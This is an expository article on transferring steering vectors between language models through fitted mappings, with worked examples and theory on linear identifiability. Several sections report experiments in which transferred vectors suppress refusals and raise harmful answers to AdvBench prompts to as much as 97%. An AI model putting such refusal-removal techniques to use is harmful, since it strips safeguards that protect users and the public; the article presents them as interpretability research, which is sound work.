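# Transferring Steering Vectors Between Neural Networks Through Learned Mappings

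## Steering vectors and why they cannot be copied between models

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal state as it runs, to change what the network does. Steering vectors can make a chat model refuse harmless requests, use more positive wording, or answer "I don't know" more often. A vector works in the network it came from, but it cannot be copied into a different one, because it either has the wrong number of entries or points in a direction that represents something else there. Since 2025, several groups have tried to solve this problem. They run the same texts through two networks, fit a mapping (a function that predicts one network's internal state from the other's), and apply the mapping to the steering vector. Their results bear on whether separately trained networks come to represent the world in the same way.

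### Activations and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. The vector at a given layer and token position is the model's activation there.

A transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives. The running total is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Its width, the number of values in the vector, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final activation into a score for every possible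 next token. Steering is possible because layers add to the stream, so whatever enters it at one layer remains for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

### Making a vector and applying it

Refusal makes a good worked example because refusals are easy to count. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of eleven chat models and recorded the activation at the last token of every prompt, in most cases halfway up the stack. They averaged the activations in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

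v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is a difference of means. Averaging washes out much of what varies from prompt to prompt within a set, such as length or phrasing, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common. What remains is the refusal direction, together with anything else that happens to differ between the two sets. To steer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activation h at the same layer while the model wrote its answer:

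h → h + a·v

The number a sets the steering strength. For each model, the team looked for the lowest strength that made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. At that strength, Gemma-2-2B refused 100% of harmless test prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused 57%.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used the difference between the activations for a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one expressing love and the other hate. Averaging over many pairs has since become common and is called contrastive activation addition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) chooses this method over more elaborate ones, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) builds on the same two formulas.

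A vector made this way is specific to one layer as well as to one model. In Qwen2.5-72B, Armstrong and colleagues got no refusals at any strength with the direction they took from halfway through the layers, and full refusal with the one from three quarters of the way through. Models also differ in the scale of their activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much activations vary per coordinate among texts with the same label, and found about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. An addition large enough to disrupt the Llama model would have almost no effect on the Gemma model, so both teams set the strength relative to the length of the receiving model's activations.

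Adding one fixed vector can steer a model even on prompts that were not used to make the vector. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. On this view, how far an activation lies along the sentiment direction indicates how positive the text is, and pushing the activation further along makes the model behave as though the text were more positive. The hypothesis does not cover every concept, and even refusal may need several directions when the requests are more varied.

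A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it. Researchers call a direction used only for detection a probe, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe and the best steering vector are different directions. For truthfulness, in three models, the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. A probe that works in a second model is therefore weaker evidence than a steering vector that works there.

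### Why a copied vector fails

The first obstacle is that models can differ in width, the number of values in each activation. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has activations of 512 numbers. A steering vector of that length cannot be added directly to activations of 1,280 numbers, and there is no rule for choosing which of the 1,280 coordinates its 512 values should be added to.

Copying a steering vector can fail even between models of equal width, because they can use different coordinates for the same content. For example, suppose the activations of an imaginary model A have only two numbers, the first tracking sentiment and the second formality. Model B computes the same thing, but with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

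| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, positive reviews | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Mean activation, negative reviews | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Steering vector (the difference) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Where later layers find sentiment | first number | second number |

Both models give the same output for every text. Copying A's vector, (2, 0), into B raises the first number by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. In B, the first number is formality with its sign reversed and the second is sentiment, so the text becomes less formal but its sentiment stays the same. With a rotation of 60 degrees, the copy would keep half its effect on sentiment, and at 180 degrees it would make the text more negative. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves a vector with a typical overlap of about 4% with its original direction (one divided by the square root of 512), so a copy would lose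 almost all of its intended effect.

Real transformers allow this freedom. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves a precise version for models that use RMSNorm, a step between layers that divides each activation by its length. The proof applies an arbitrary rotation to the embeddings, so that every activation starts out rotated. It builds the reverse rotation into each layer's input matrix, so that the layer's inner computation receives the same numbers as before. It also rotates each layer's output matrix, so that what the layer adds agrees with the rotated stream, and undoes the rotation at the final matrix. Rotation doesn't change an activation's length, so RMSNorm works as before and the model's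 predictions are identical.

Some models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction treats one direction differently from the rest. The theorem therefore does not apply directly, but Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

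Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the rotation to a trained transformer. The model's loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. They also found that a typical layer of their 1,280-wide model had 20 to 60 coordinates that took extreme values, which they provisionally attribute to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. A trained model's coordinates are therefore not wholly arbitrary, but this gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 to represent the same thing in two models.

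The evidence on how separate training runs differ in practice comes from small models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared nine versions of Pythia-70m that started from different random seeds and computed the rotation that best aligned the activations of pairs of versions. These rotations were as far from "no rotation" as randomly drawn ones would be (31.99 on average, where chance predicts 32.00), and renumbering the coordinates barely reduced the distance. This is strong evidence against the coordinates lining up by themselves. The distance alone does not prove that the versions share a structure, because the best-fitting rotation between two unrelated sets of activations would also look random.

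McCann also copied three difference-of-means vectors (for sentiment, a choice between names, and the size of numbers) from one Pythia version into others without translating them. The vectors disturbed the receiving models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. He calls this "inverted" transfer, which is misleading because he measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed in the opposite direction.

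Copying can work when something aligns the models' coordinates, such as shared input and output weights, which models from different developers don't have. McCann trained a much smaller network to track nested brackets, then gave four new versions the original's input and output weights and froze them. A vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights hold fixed, worked about as well in the new versions as in the original (1.02 times the effect). A second vector, for suppressing the network's signal that a sequence is invalid, needed roughly four times the strength, and a third did damage at a strength that had no effect in the original.

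### What a translated vector could show

If the two models' activations differed only by a rotation, a few shared inputs would be enough to find it. Suppose we know nothing about the imaginary models except that one text gives (1, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B, while another gives (3, 1) in A and (−1, 3) in B. Those two pairs determine the matrix that turns A's activations into B's, and the matrix sends (2, 0) to (0, 2), which is B's own sentiment vector. Real models differ in width and quite possibly in more than a rotation, so a good matrix may not exist. Researchers run a set of shared inputs, called the anchor data, through both models, fit the best mapping they can, usually by some form of least squares, and then test how well it works.

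The source model is the one where the vector was found, and the target model is the one that receives it. The question is whether a mapping between the two, fitted without information about the vector's purpose, can turn the source's vector into one that steers the target. Sadeghi and Becker observe that when the anchor texts are neutral, the transferred vector can work only to the extent that the mapping matches the directions along which the two models encode the concept. Successful transfer does not imply that the two representations are identical.

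One reason to transfer steering vectors is to avoid expensive training. *VERS* (2026) describes a system that puts activations into words and rebuilds activations from those words. Training it on a model with 1.7 billion parameters was expensive, and so would be retraining it for every larger model. A mapped steering direction still shortened the reasoning of larger models, up to 235 billion parameters, and reduced the passages in which they expressed doubt. However, its strength needed tuning for each model, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. The savings also depend on the vector. Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction directly in the target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it worked nearly as well as the translated one, so translation saved them nothing.

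Transferring refusal vectors is of scientific interest. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, across architectures and kinds of data. Much of the work on such claims measures how similar models' activations are, but two models could score as very similar in ways that don't affect what either does. Steering intervenes on the activations, so it can test whether a similarity affects behaviour. If a direction from one model changes another model's behaviour in the intended way, the correspondence between them extends to something the second model uses.

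To judge a translated vector, researchers need a yardstick, and the natural one is the native vector: the steering vector they compute directly in the target model. Recovery is the share of the native vector's effect that the translated vector reproduces:

recovery = (effect with translated vector − effect with no vector) / (effect with native vector − effect with no vector)

Suppose a target model refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 92% with its native vector and 56% with the translated one. Recovery is then (56 − 2) / (92 − 2), or 60%. It can exceed 100%, if the translated vector beats the native one, or fall below zero. Recovery means little if the native vector barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts without steering, and its native vector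 raised refusals of harmless prompts to just 20%.

The comparison also has to account for steering strength, since stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects. Armstrong and colleagues hold the strength fixed for each target. Sadeghi and Becker instead fix the size of the side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences, and compare how much steering each direction achieves at that level.

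Recovery alone does not rule out that any push of the same size would have worked, so experimenters also test a control direction. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know", abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions to which the models had been giving wrong and unstable answers. A random direction with the same side effect also raised abstentions, by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the increase was not specific to the steering vector.

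Different controls rule out different errors. A random direction of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would produce the effect, and choosing one at right angles to the native vector removes any accidental overlap between the two. Armstrong and colleagues also send a random source direction through the mapping, to check whether the mapping turns any input into a vector with a strong effect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) includes a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs, in which each concept in one model is matched with the wrong concept in the other. Researchers must also choose how much weaker the controls' effects have to be. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an effect as specific to the direction only if every control produces less than 50% of it.

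## How a mapping between two models is fitted and used

To translate a steering vector, researchers have to choose which activations to pair, what kind of mapping to fit, which layers to match and how strongly to apply the translated vector. Some of these choices change the vector's direction.

### Pairing the activations

The anchor data are usually ordinary text, unrelated to the behaviour that the vector controls. Each text produces a pair of activations, one from each model. Models from different developers split text into different tokens, so the fifth token in one model may not correspond to the fifth in the other. Taking the activation at the last token avoids this problem. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) point out that only the last position has access to the whole prompt, because a language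 model processes text from left to right. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used only models from one family that share a tokenizer.

The amount of anchor data varies widely. Bello and colleagues collected activations on ten million tokens for their base models, while Sudakov and colleagues used about 1,000 training prompts. A matrix that maps a Gemma-2-2B activation (2,304 numbers) to a Gemma-2-9B activation (3,584 numbers) has more than eight million entries. A thousand prompts can cover at most a thousand independent directions in the source model's space, so how the matrix maps the remaining directions depends on the fitting method.

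### Affine mappings and ridge regression

Let s be the source model's activation for a text and t the target model's activation for the same text. An affine mapping has the form

t ≈ M s + c

where M is a matrix and c is a constant vector. To fit it, subtract each model's mean activation and line up the results as the columns of two matrices, S for the source and T for the target. Ridge regression finds the M that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of M's squared entries. The solution is

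M = T Sᵀ (S Sᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns and I is the identity matrix. The constant is then c = mean(t) − M · mean(s).

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. When there are fewer anchors than coordinates, S Sᵀ has no inverse, and infinitely many matrices fit the anchors equally well. The penalty gives a single solution with small entries.

Take two imaginary models, A and B, with two numbers per activation. The anchors in A are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and whenever A holds (x, y), B holds (−y, 3x). B is thus rotated by 90 degrees, as in the earlier example, and also represents A's first coordinate three times as strongly. Least squares finds this relation exactly:

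M = [0 −1; 3 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The vector (1, 1) in A becomes (−1, 3) in B.

The penalty shrinks a vector most along directions in which the anchor data vary little, so the choice of anchors affects what transfers. Suppose the last two anchors had been (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), so that the texts hardly varied along A's second coordinate. With λ = 0.1, ridge regression sends (1, 1) to about (−0.17, 2.86). Most of the second component's contribution is lost, even though the relation between the models is unchanged.

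### The Procrustes map

A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect. It starts from the cross-product matrix T Sᵀ, which also appears in the ridge formula, and splits it by singular value decomposition into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation:

T Sᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

R = U Vᵀ

The Procrustes map R = U Vᵀ leaves out Σ, which contains the stretches. A rotation doesn't change the length of any activation, so minimising the error means maximising the overlap between the rotated source activations and the target activations. R is the best fit because it does this by turning each direction in A onto its matching direction in B.

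In the example, T Sᵀ is [0 −2; 6 0], which stretches by factors of 6 and 2. Removing the stretches leaves R = [0 −1; 1 0], a rotation by 90 degrees, which sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The cosine between this and the affine result, (−1, 3), is 0.89 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

A Procrustes map has fewer free parameters than an unconstrained linear map, so it is less likely to overfit and is a stricter test of whether two models share a geometry. Its basic form requires models of equal width; otherwise researchers must first reduce both spaces to the same number of dimensions. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the fit unless the activations are standardized first.

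### Nonlinear mappings and mappings from word vectors

A neural network can replace the matrix. In an autoencoder mapping, one part compresses the source activation into a shorter code and another expands the code to the target's width. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on such a mapping and had mixed or negative results with affine mappings. They also fitted it on the data they had used to derive their steering vectors, which gave it an advantage over a mapping fitted on unrelated text.

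When the mapping f is nonlinear, the translation of a vector v depends on the activation h to which it is added. Adding v to h changes the output by f(h + v) − f(h), which equals M v for every h only if f is affine. For example, if B's coordinate were the larger of x and zero, raising x from −2 to −1 would not change it, but raising x from 1 to 2 would increase it by 1. Researchers therefore have to translate the change separately for each activation or average it over many. A flexible network might also fit the anchors well when the two models have little simple structure in common, so a good fit is weaker evidence of a shared linear space than it would be for an affine mapping.

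Researchers can also fit a mapping without running any text through the models, using their token embeddings or their unembeddings (each token's row in the final scoring matrix). If the two vocabularies overlap, the mapping can be fitted to pairs of vectors for the shared tokens. Such a mapping relates the first or last stages of the two networks, so using it on a steering vector from a middle layer assumes that the same relationship holds between their residual streams at that depth.

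### Carrying vectors and probes across

A steering vector is a displacement, the difference between two activations. If s₁ and s₂ are the means on two sets of prompts, the mapping gives M s₁ + c and M s₂ + c, and the constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

(M s₁ + c) − (M s₂ + c) = M (s₁ − s₂)

Sadeghi and Becker follow this rule. Bello and colleagues instead keep the constant, writing the translated vector as A v + p, where A is their matrix and p is the constant. This changes little if p is short compared with A v, but a long p can largely determine the direction of the result. Suppose B's activations were (−y + 10, 3x). The translation of (1, 1) should still be (−1, 3), but adding the constant gives (9, 3), which is at a right angle to it. The formula would also translate a steering vector of zero into p, and two opposite vectors would no longer have opposite translations.

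Probes need a different rule. A probe w gives each activation of model A a score, w · s, and its translation should give the same score when applied to B's activations. This requires a way of getting from B to A, so researchers fit a second mapping in the reverse direction, s ≈ N t + d. Substituting it into the score gives

w · s ≈ w · (N t + d) = (Nᵀ w) · t + w · d

The probe to use in B is therefore Nᵀ w, the transpose of the reverse matrix applied to w. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change the ranking of the texts, but it would affect a detector with a fixed threshold.

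The matrix N is generally not the inverse of M, which has no inverse when the models differ in width. Even at equal width, both fits shrink their predictions because they cannot predict perfectly. For example, if two standardized numbers have a correlation of 0.8, the best slope for predicting either from the other is 0.8, so mapping a number in one direction and then back shrinks it to 0.64 of its original size. Sadeghi and Becker credit both transfer rules to Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained the two mappings together so that each would undo the other.

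In the imaginary models the fit is perfect, so N = [0 ⅓; −1 0] is the inverse of M. The probe rule turns the vector (1, 1) into (−1, ⅓), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the steering result, (−1, 3). The table shows what each candidate does in B, expressed in A's coordinates. The original vector adds 1 to both x and y, and the original probe computes x + y.

| Translation of (1, 1) | Result in B | Change it makes, in A's coordinates | Score it gives as a probe |
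|---|---|---|---|
| Steering rule (M) | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | 9x + y |
| Probe rule (Nᵀ) | (−1, ⅓) | (1/9, 1) | x + y |
| Procrustes map (R) | (−1, 1) | (1/3, 1) | 3x + y |

Each rule works only for its own purpose. Steering B with the translated probe would produce the full change in y but only a ninth of the change in x. A text with x = −0.5 and y = 2 scores 1.5 in A, but using the translated steering vector as a probe in B would give it a score of −2.5, which is on the wrong side of zero.

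For a Procrustes map, the reverse matrix is Rᵀ, whose transpose is R, so the two rules give the same result. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use the Procrustes map as a control. In the example, the Procrustes result lies midway between the other two, with a cosine of 0.89 to each, and is not exactly right for either purpose.

### Setting the strength

A translated vector's length is a poor guide to how strongly to apply it. In the example, the steering rule stretches (1, 1) from a length of 1.4 to 3.2, and ridge regression can shrink a vector because the anchors varied little along its direction. Researchers therefore often keep the direction and discard the length. Sadeghi and Becker do this, then scale the vector relative to the length of the target's activation. If B's activation had a length of 50 and they chose a tenth of that, they would add (−1.6, 4.7), which has length 5 and the same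 direction as (−1, 3). Bello and colleagues also scale steering vectors to unit length and compare a range of strengths.

Sudakov and colleagues take the third approach, retuning the strength on a validation set after transfer. The benefit depends on the pair of models. They moved vectors that suppress refusal into Llama-3.2-1B and measured how often it then gave harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. For a vector from Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 87% at the strength chosen in the source model and 88% after retuning. For a vector from Qwen2.5-3B, retuning raised the rate from 17% to 49%.

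Their search included negative strengths, so it would also have corrected a translated vector that pointed the wrong way. A high score after retuning is therefore evidence that the translated vector lies along the right axis, but weaker evidence that it points in the right direction along that axis.

### Choosing the layers

Models also differ in depth. The seven models Sudakov and colleagues studied have between 16 and 36 layers, so layer 14 is near the end of the shallowest and before the middle of the deepest.

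The most common solution is to match layers at the same relative depth, which pairs layer 13 of a 26-layer model with layer 16 of a 32-layer model. Bello and colleagues choose layers this way because layers at different relative depths behave differently. For refusal, however, they first searched each model for a layer where steering worked, then fitted a mapping between those two layers. Sadeghi and Becker use a layer about 44% of the way through every model.

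Another option is to count backwards from the output, pairing the last layer of one model with the last layer of the other. This makes sense if the final layers of all models do similar work in preparing the next token. Sudakov and colleagues tested a version that applies only when the model supplying the activations has at least as many layers as the model whose activations it is used to predict.

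Both schemes match each layer to exactly one layer in the other model, which may be wrong if one model uses several layers for what the other does in one. Bello and colleagues suggest predicting each target layer from all the source layers together. Sudakov and colleagues learned the matching through training.

### MATCHA, a mapping with learned layer matching

The MATCHA method predicts the activations at all of the target model's layers from those at all of the source model's layers. It first mixes the activations from the source layers, then converts the mixtures into the target's space.

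The mixing uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh information from different tokens, but applies it to layers. Each target layer has a query, a vector that training adjusts and that stays the same for every text. Each source layer has a key, which the method computes from that layer's activation on the current text. The match between query and key decides how much weight the source layer gets:

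weights = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Here Q holds the queries, K holds the keys, and d is the length of each query and key. The softmax makes the weights for each target layer positive and makes them sum to 1. These weights form a table with a row for each target layer and a column for each source layer, which researchers can inspect. A single matrix, shared by all layers, then converts each weighted average to the target's width, and a small two-layer network corrects the result. Training minimises the squared error across all layers at once.

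The team fitted MATCHA on prompts from LIMA, a small and varied collection of instructions, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models: three Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-2B. In the resulting tables, most of the weight falls on source layers at about the same relative depth as the target layer, but each target layer combines several neighbouring source layers. The pattern is less clear in pairs that include Gemma.

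A retrieval test on 300 held-out prompts measures how accurate the predictions are. Recall@1 is the share of prompts for which the prediction is closer to the true activation than to any other prompt's activation. The table below shows Recall@1 alongside the steering results on AdvBench, both averaged over the model pairs from the published figures.

| Method | How it matches layers | Recall@1 | Harmful answers after steering |
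|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | learned, many-to-many | 0.83 | 43% |
| Relative depth | one-to-one | 0.72 | 31% |
| Command-V | one-to-one, by relative depth | 0.61 | 35% |
| CKA | many-to-many, weighted by similarity | 0.59 | 38% |
| HOT | many-to-many, by optimal transport | 0.04 | 36% |

MATCHA has the best retrieval by a clear margin, but layer matching explains only part of its lead over earlier work. Command-V fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. The relative-depth baseline uses the same kind of layer matching as Command-V but with MATCHA's shared conversion step, which raises recall by 0.11. Learning the layer matching adds another 0.11. On a score based on the next tokens that the predicted activations imply, MATCHA leads the best alternative by only 0.005 to 0.014. The paper's labels "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger" refer to the number of layers, so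 Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) to Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) counts as bigger to smaller.

Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is many-to-many and depends on the input. As evidence, they report that retrieval gets worse when each target layer may use only its highest-weighted source layer, but some loss was to be expected because they had trained those weights for use together. Fixed layer weights also did worse overall, but freezing MATCHA's weights at their average gave the best next-token score in 12 of the 42 pairs, compared with 21 for the full method, though it failed badly in a few others.

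For steering, they took a difference-of-means refusal vector at the best layer of one model and used it to suppress refusals in another. (The paper calls the model that receives the vector the "source", the reverse of the usage here.) For every token that the target model writes, the procedure is:

1. Run the target model normally and record its activations at all layers.
2. Map them into the source model's space.
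3. Make a copy and add the steering vector to it at the vector's own layer.
4. Map both versions back and subtract the unsteered one from the steered one.
5. Run the target model on the same token again, adding the differences at the corresponding layers.

The subtraction in step 4 removes constants and round-trip errors, so a vector of zero strength has exactly zero effect. Transferring a probe is simpler. The researchers map the second model's activations into the space where the probe was trained and apply the probe there. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the transpose rule.

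The steering results are much less consistent than the retrieval scores. Vectors transferred well between Llama models, producing harmful answers to 69% to 90% of AdvBench prompts, with almost no variation between training runs of the mapping. Between Qwen models, the rate ranged from 2% to 65%, so transfer within a family did not always work. Llama models given vectors from Qwen or Gemma had rates from 8% to 91%, while the rate in Gemma never exceeded 26%, whichever model the vector came from. For some pairs, the results also varied widely between runs. For example, the vector from Qwen2.5-3B produced a rate of 37% in Llama-3.2-3B, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

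The paper's detailed results do not support its claim that MATCHA has a wide lead in steering. MATCHA was the best method in only 10 to 12 of the 42 pairs on each of three sets of harmful requests. A plain two-layer network, trained on the concatenated activations of all layers, averaged 45% on AdvBench, slightly more than MATCHA, but the paper's chart of averages omits it. The relative-depth baseline scored between 0% and 4% in eight pairs, probably because its one-to-one matching skipped the layer that held the steering vector, so nothing reached the target. Those eight pairs account for about 8 points of MATCHA's 13-point lead over that baseline.

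How accurately a mapping predicted activations was thus a poor guide to how well it steered. HOT almost never retrieved the right activation, yet it steered better than the relative-depth baseline on average and was the best method in eight pairs on AdvBench. Steering only requires a mapping to preserve one direction, while retrieval depends on everything that distinguishes one prompt from another.

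A transfer can fail because of the mapping even when the target model has a matching direction. When the refusal vector from Qwen2.5-1.5B was transferred to Llama-3.1-8B, 8% of answers were harmful with MATCHA and 97% were harmful when the researchers matched the last layers instead. The second result shows that the vector could steer the Llama model, so the mapping caused the first failure.

### Earlier work on connecting separate models

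Fitting a matrix between two separately trained spaces began with machine translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word vectors separately for different languages and used a bilingual dictionary as anchor data. They fitted a matrix on the known word pairs, then translated other words by mapping an English word's vector into the Spanish space and finding the nearest Spanish word. Later work on translation often restricted the matrix to a rotation, which is the Procrustes map. Sudakov and colleagues use retrieval scores partly modelled on this literature.

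Model stitching applied learned mappings to the activations inside neural networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer and measured the combined network's accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) revived the method and found that networks trained in quite different ways could be joined with little loss of accuracy. Like steering, stitching tests whether the second network can use what it receives. But researchers usually train the connecting layer to make the combined network succeed at its task, so the layer may work without reproducing the second network's own activations. The mappings used for steering vectors are trained to reproduce those activations, and their training doesn't reward the behaviour that the vector is supposed to cause.

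Moschella and colleagues (2023) showed that some comparisons between models need no fitted mapping. They describe each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of anchor inputs, which they call a relative representation. Rotating a model's space leaves every cosine unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation give identical descriptions, and a component trained on one model's descriptions can work with the other's. Stretching some directions more than others does change the cosines. In the example above, the cosine between (1, 1) and the anchor (1, 0) is 0.71 in A, but 0.95 between their counterparts in B. An affine mapping can account for that difference, so it can succeed where relative representations and Procrustes maps fall short.

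## Theory: why a linear mapping between models might exist

Researchers can fit an affine mapping between any two models, but it will be accurate only if the models' activations are close to affine transformations of each other. One theoretical reason to expect this is that, under certain conditions, two models that make the same predictions must have linearly related final activations. Another relies on the assumption that models trained on similar data learn the same features.

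### Models with identical predictions

A statistical model is identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks don't have this property, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that many networks have a weaker property called linear identifiability. If two such networks make identical predictions, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation.

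The theorem covers models that score each possible output with a dot product, including GPT-2, BERT and most image classifiers. In a language model, let f(x) be the final activation after text x, and g(y) the unembedding of token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

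log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂))

If models A and B make identical predictions, the left side is the same for both, so each pair of tokens gives a linear equation relating A's activation to B's. If there are as many independent equations as the activation has coordinates, one activation determines the other.

For example, suppose the vocabulary of models A and B consists of the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe". The table gives the unembeddings of "yes" and "no", each minus that of "maybe", and the resulting log-odds.

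| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Final activation | (x, y) | (u, v) |
| "yes" minus "maybe" | (1, 0) | (0, ⅓) |
| "no" minus "maybe" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Log-odds of "yes" over "maybe" | x | v/3 |
| Log-odds of "no" over "maybe" | y | −u |

Identical predictions require v/3 = x and −u = y, so B's activation must be (−y, 3x). This is the relation that least squares found from anchor data in the earlier example, and here it follows from the unembeddings alone. The general proof puts the difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, L_A and L_B, and solves

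L_Bᵀ f_B(x) = L_Aᵀ f_A(x), so f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹ L_Aᵀ f_A(x)

Both matrices must have an inverse, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires the vocabulary to have more tokens than the activation has coordinates, and the tokens' unembeddings to spread in every direction. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in its activations.

The team also tested how closely trained networks match the theorem's prediction. In a simulation with 18 classes and activations of two numbers each, they measured canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of activations is an exact linear transformation of the other. The correlation rose to its maximum during training. For image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it increased with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000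 sentences and found that the final layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. This result fits the theory, but the theorem does not strictly apply because the four models differ in width and make different predictions.

### When predictions are only nearly identical

No two separately trained language models make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' representations can be far from linearly related even when their predictions are nearly identical as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

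Their proof constructs a counterexample. In the first model, the activations form clusters, each near the unembedding of its most likely token. The second model rearranges the clusters and moves the unembeddings with them. The most likely token for every text stays the same, but the two models assign different probabilities to the unlikely tokens. Lengthening the unembeddings shifts probability in both models onto the most likely token, until the unlikely tokens have almost none. In a numerical version, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

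Roeder and colleagues' proof uses the probability ratios between all tokens, however unlikely. But a very unlikely token contributes almost nothing to the KL divergence or the training loss, so two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still have unrelated final activations.

There is weaker evidence that models with nearly identical predictions learn different representations in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 whose final activations had only two dimensions. In one classifier, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55, although their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so they differed considerably on individual images.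 The example therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly identical predictions. It is also harder to keep all similar classes close together in two dimensions than in the many dimensions of a language model.

The team also defined a stricter distance that gives weight to unlikely outputs. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2dε, where d is the models' width, on a scale where 1 means almost no relationship. For a width of 2,304, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002. The bound is loose, however, and in small synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Larger models may therefore be more alike than the theory guarantees.

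### Different widths and earlier layers

Roeder and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the two models have equal widths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and the diversity condition by separating the part of the final activation that affects the next-token probabilities from the part that does not. If two models make identical predictions, the parts that affect the probabilities are linearly related. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

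The part of the representation that affects predictions must also have the same number of dimensions in both models. If Gemma-2-2B used all 2,304 of its dimensions and Gemma-2-9B used all 3,584, they could not make identical predictions, and the theorem would not apply. The proof also requires a shared vocabulary, which models from different developers usually lack. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

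The paper's title refers to its main consequence. Suppose a linear probe on a model's final activations can tell whether a text is in English, using only the part of those activations that affects predictions. Under the paper's conditions, every other model with the same predictions has such a probe too. However, two vectors that are parallel in one model may be parallel in another only within the part that affects predictions.

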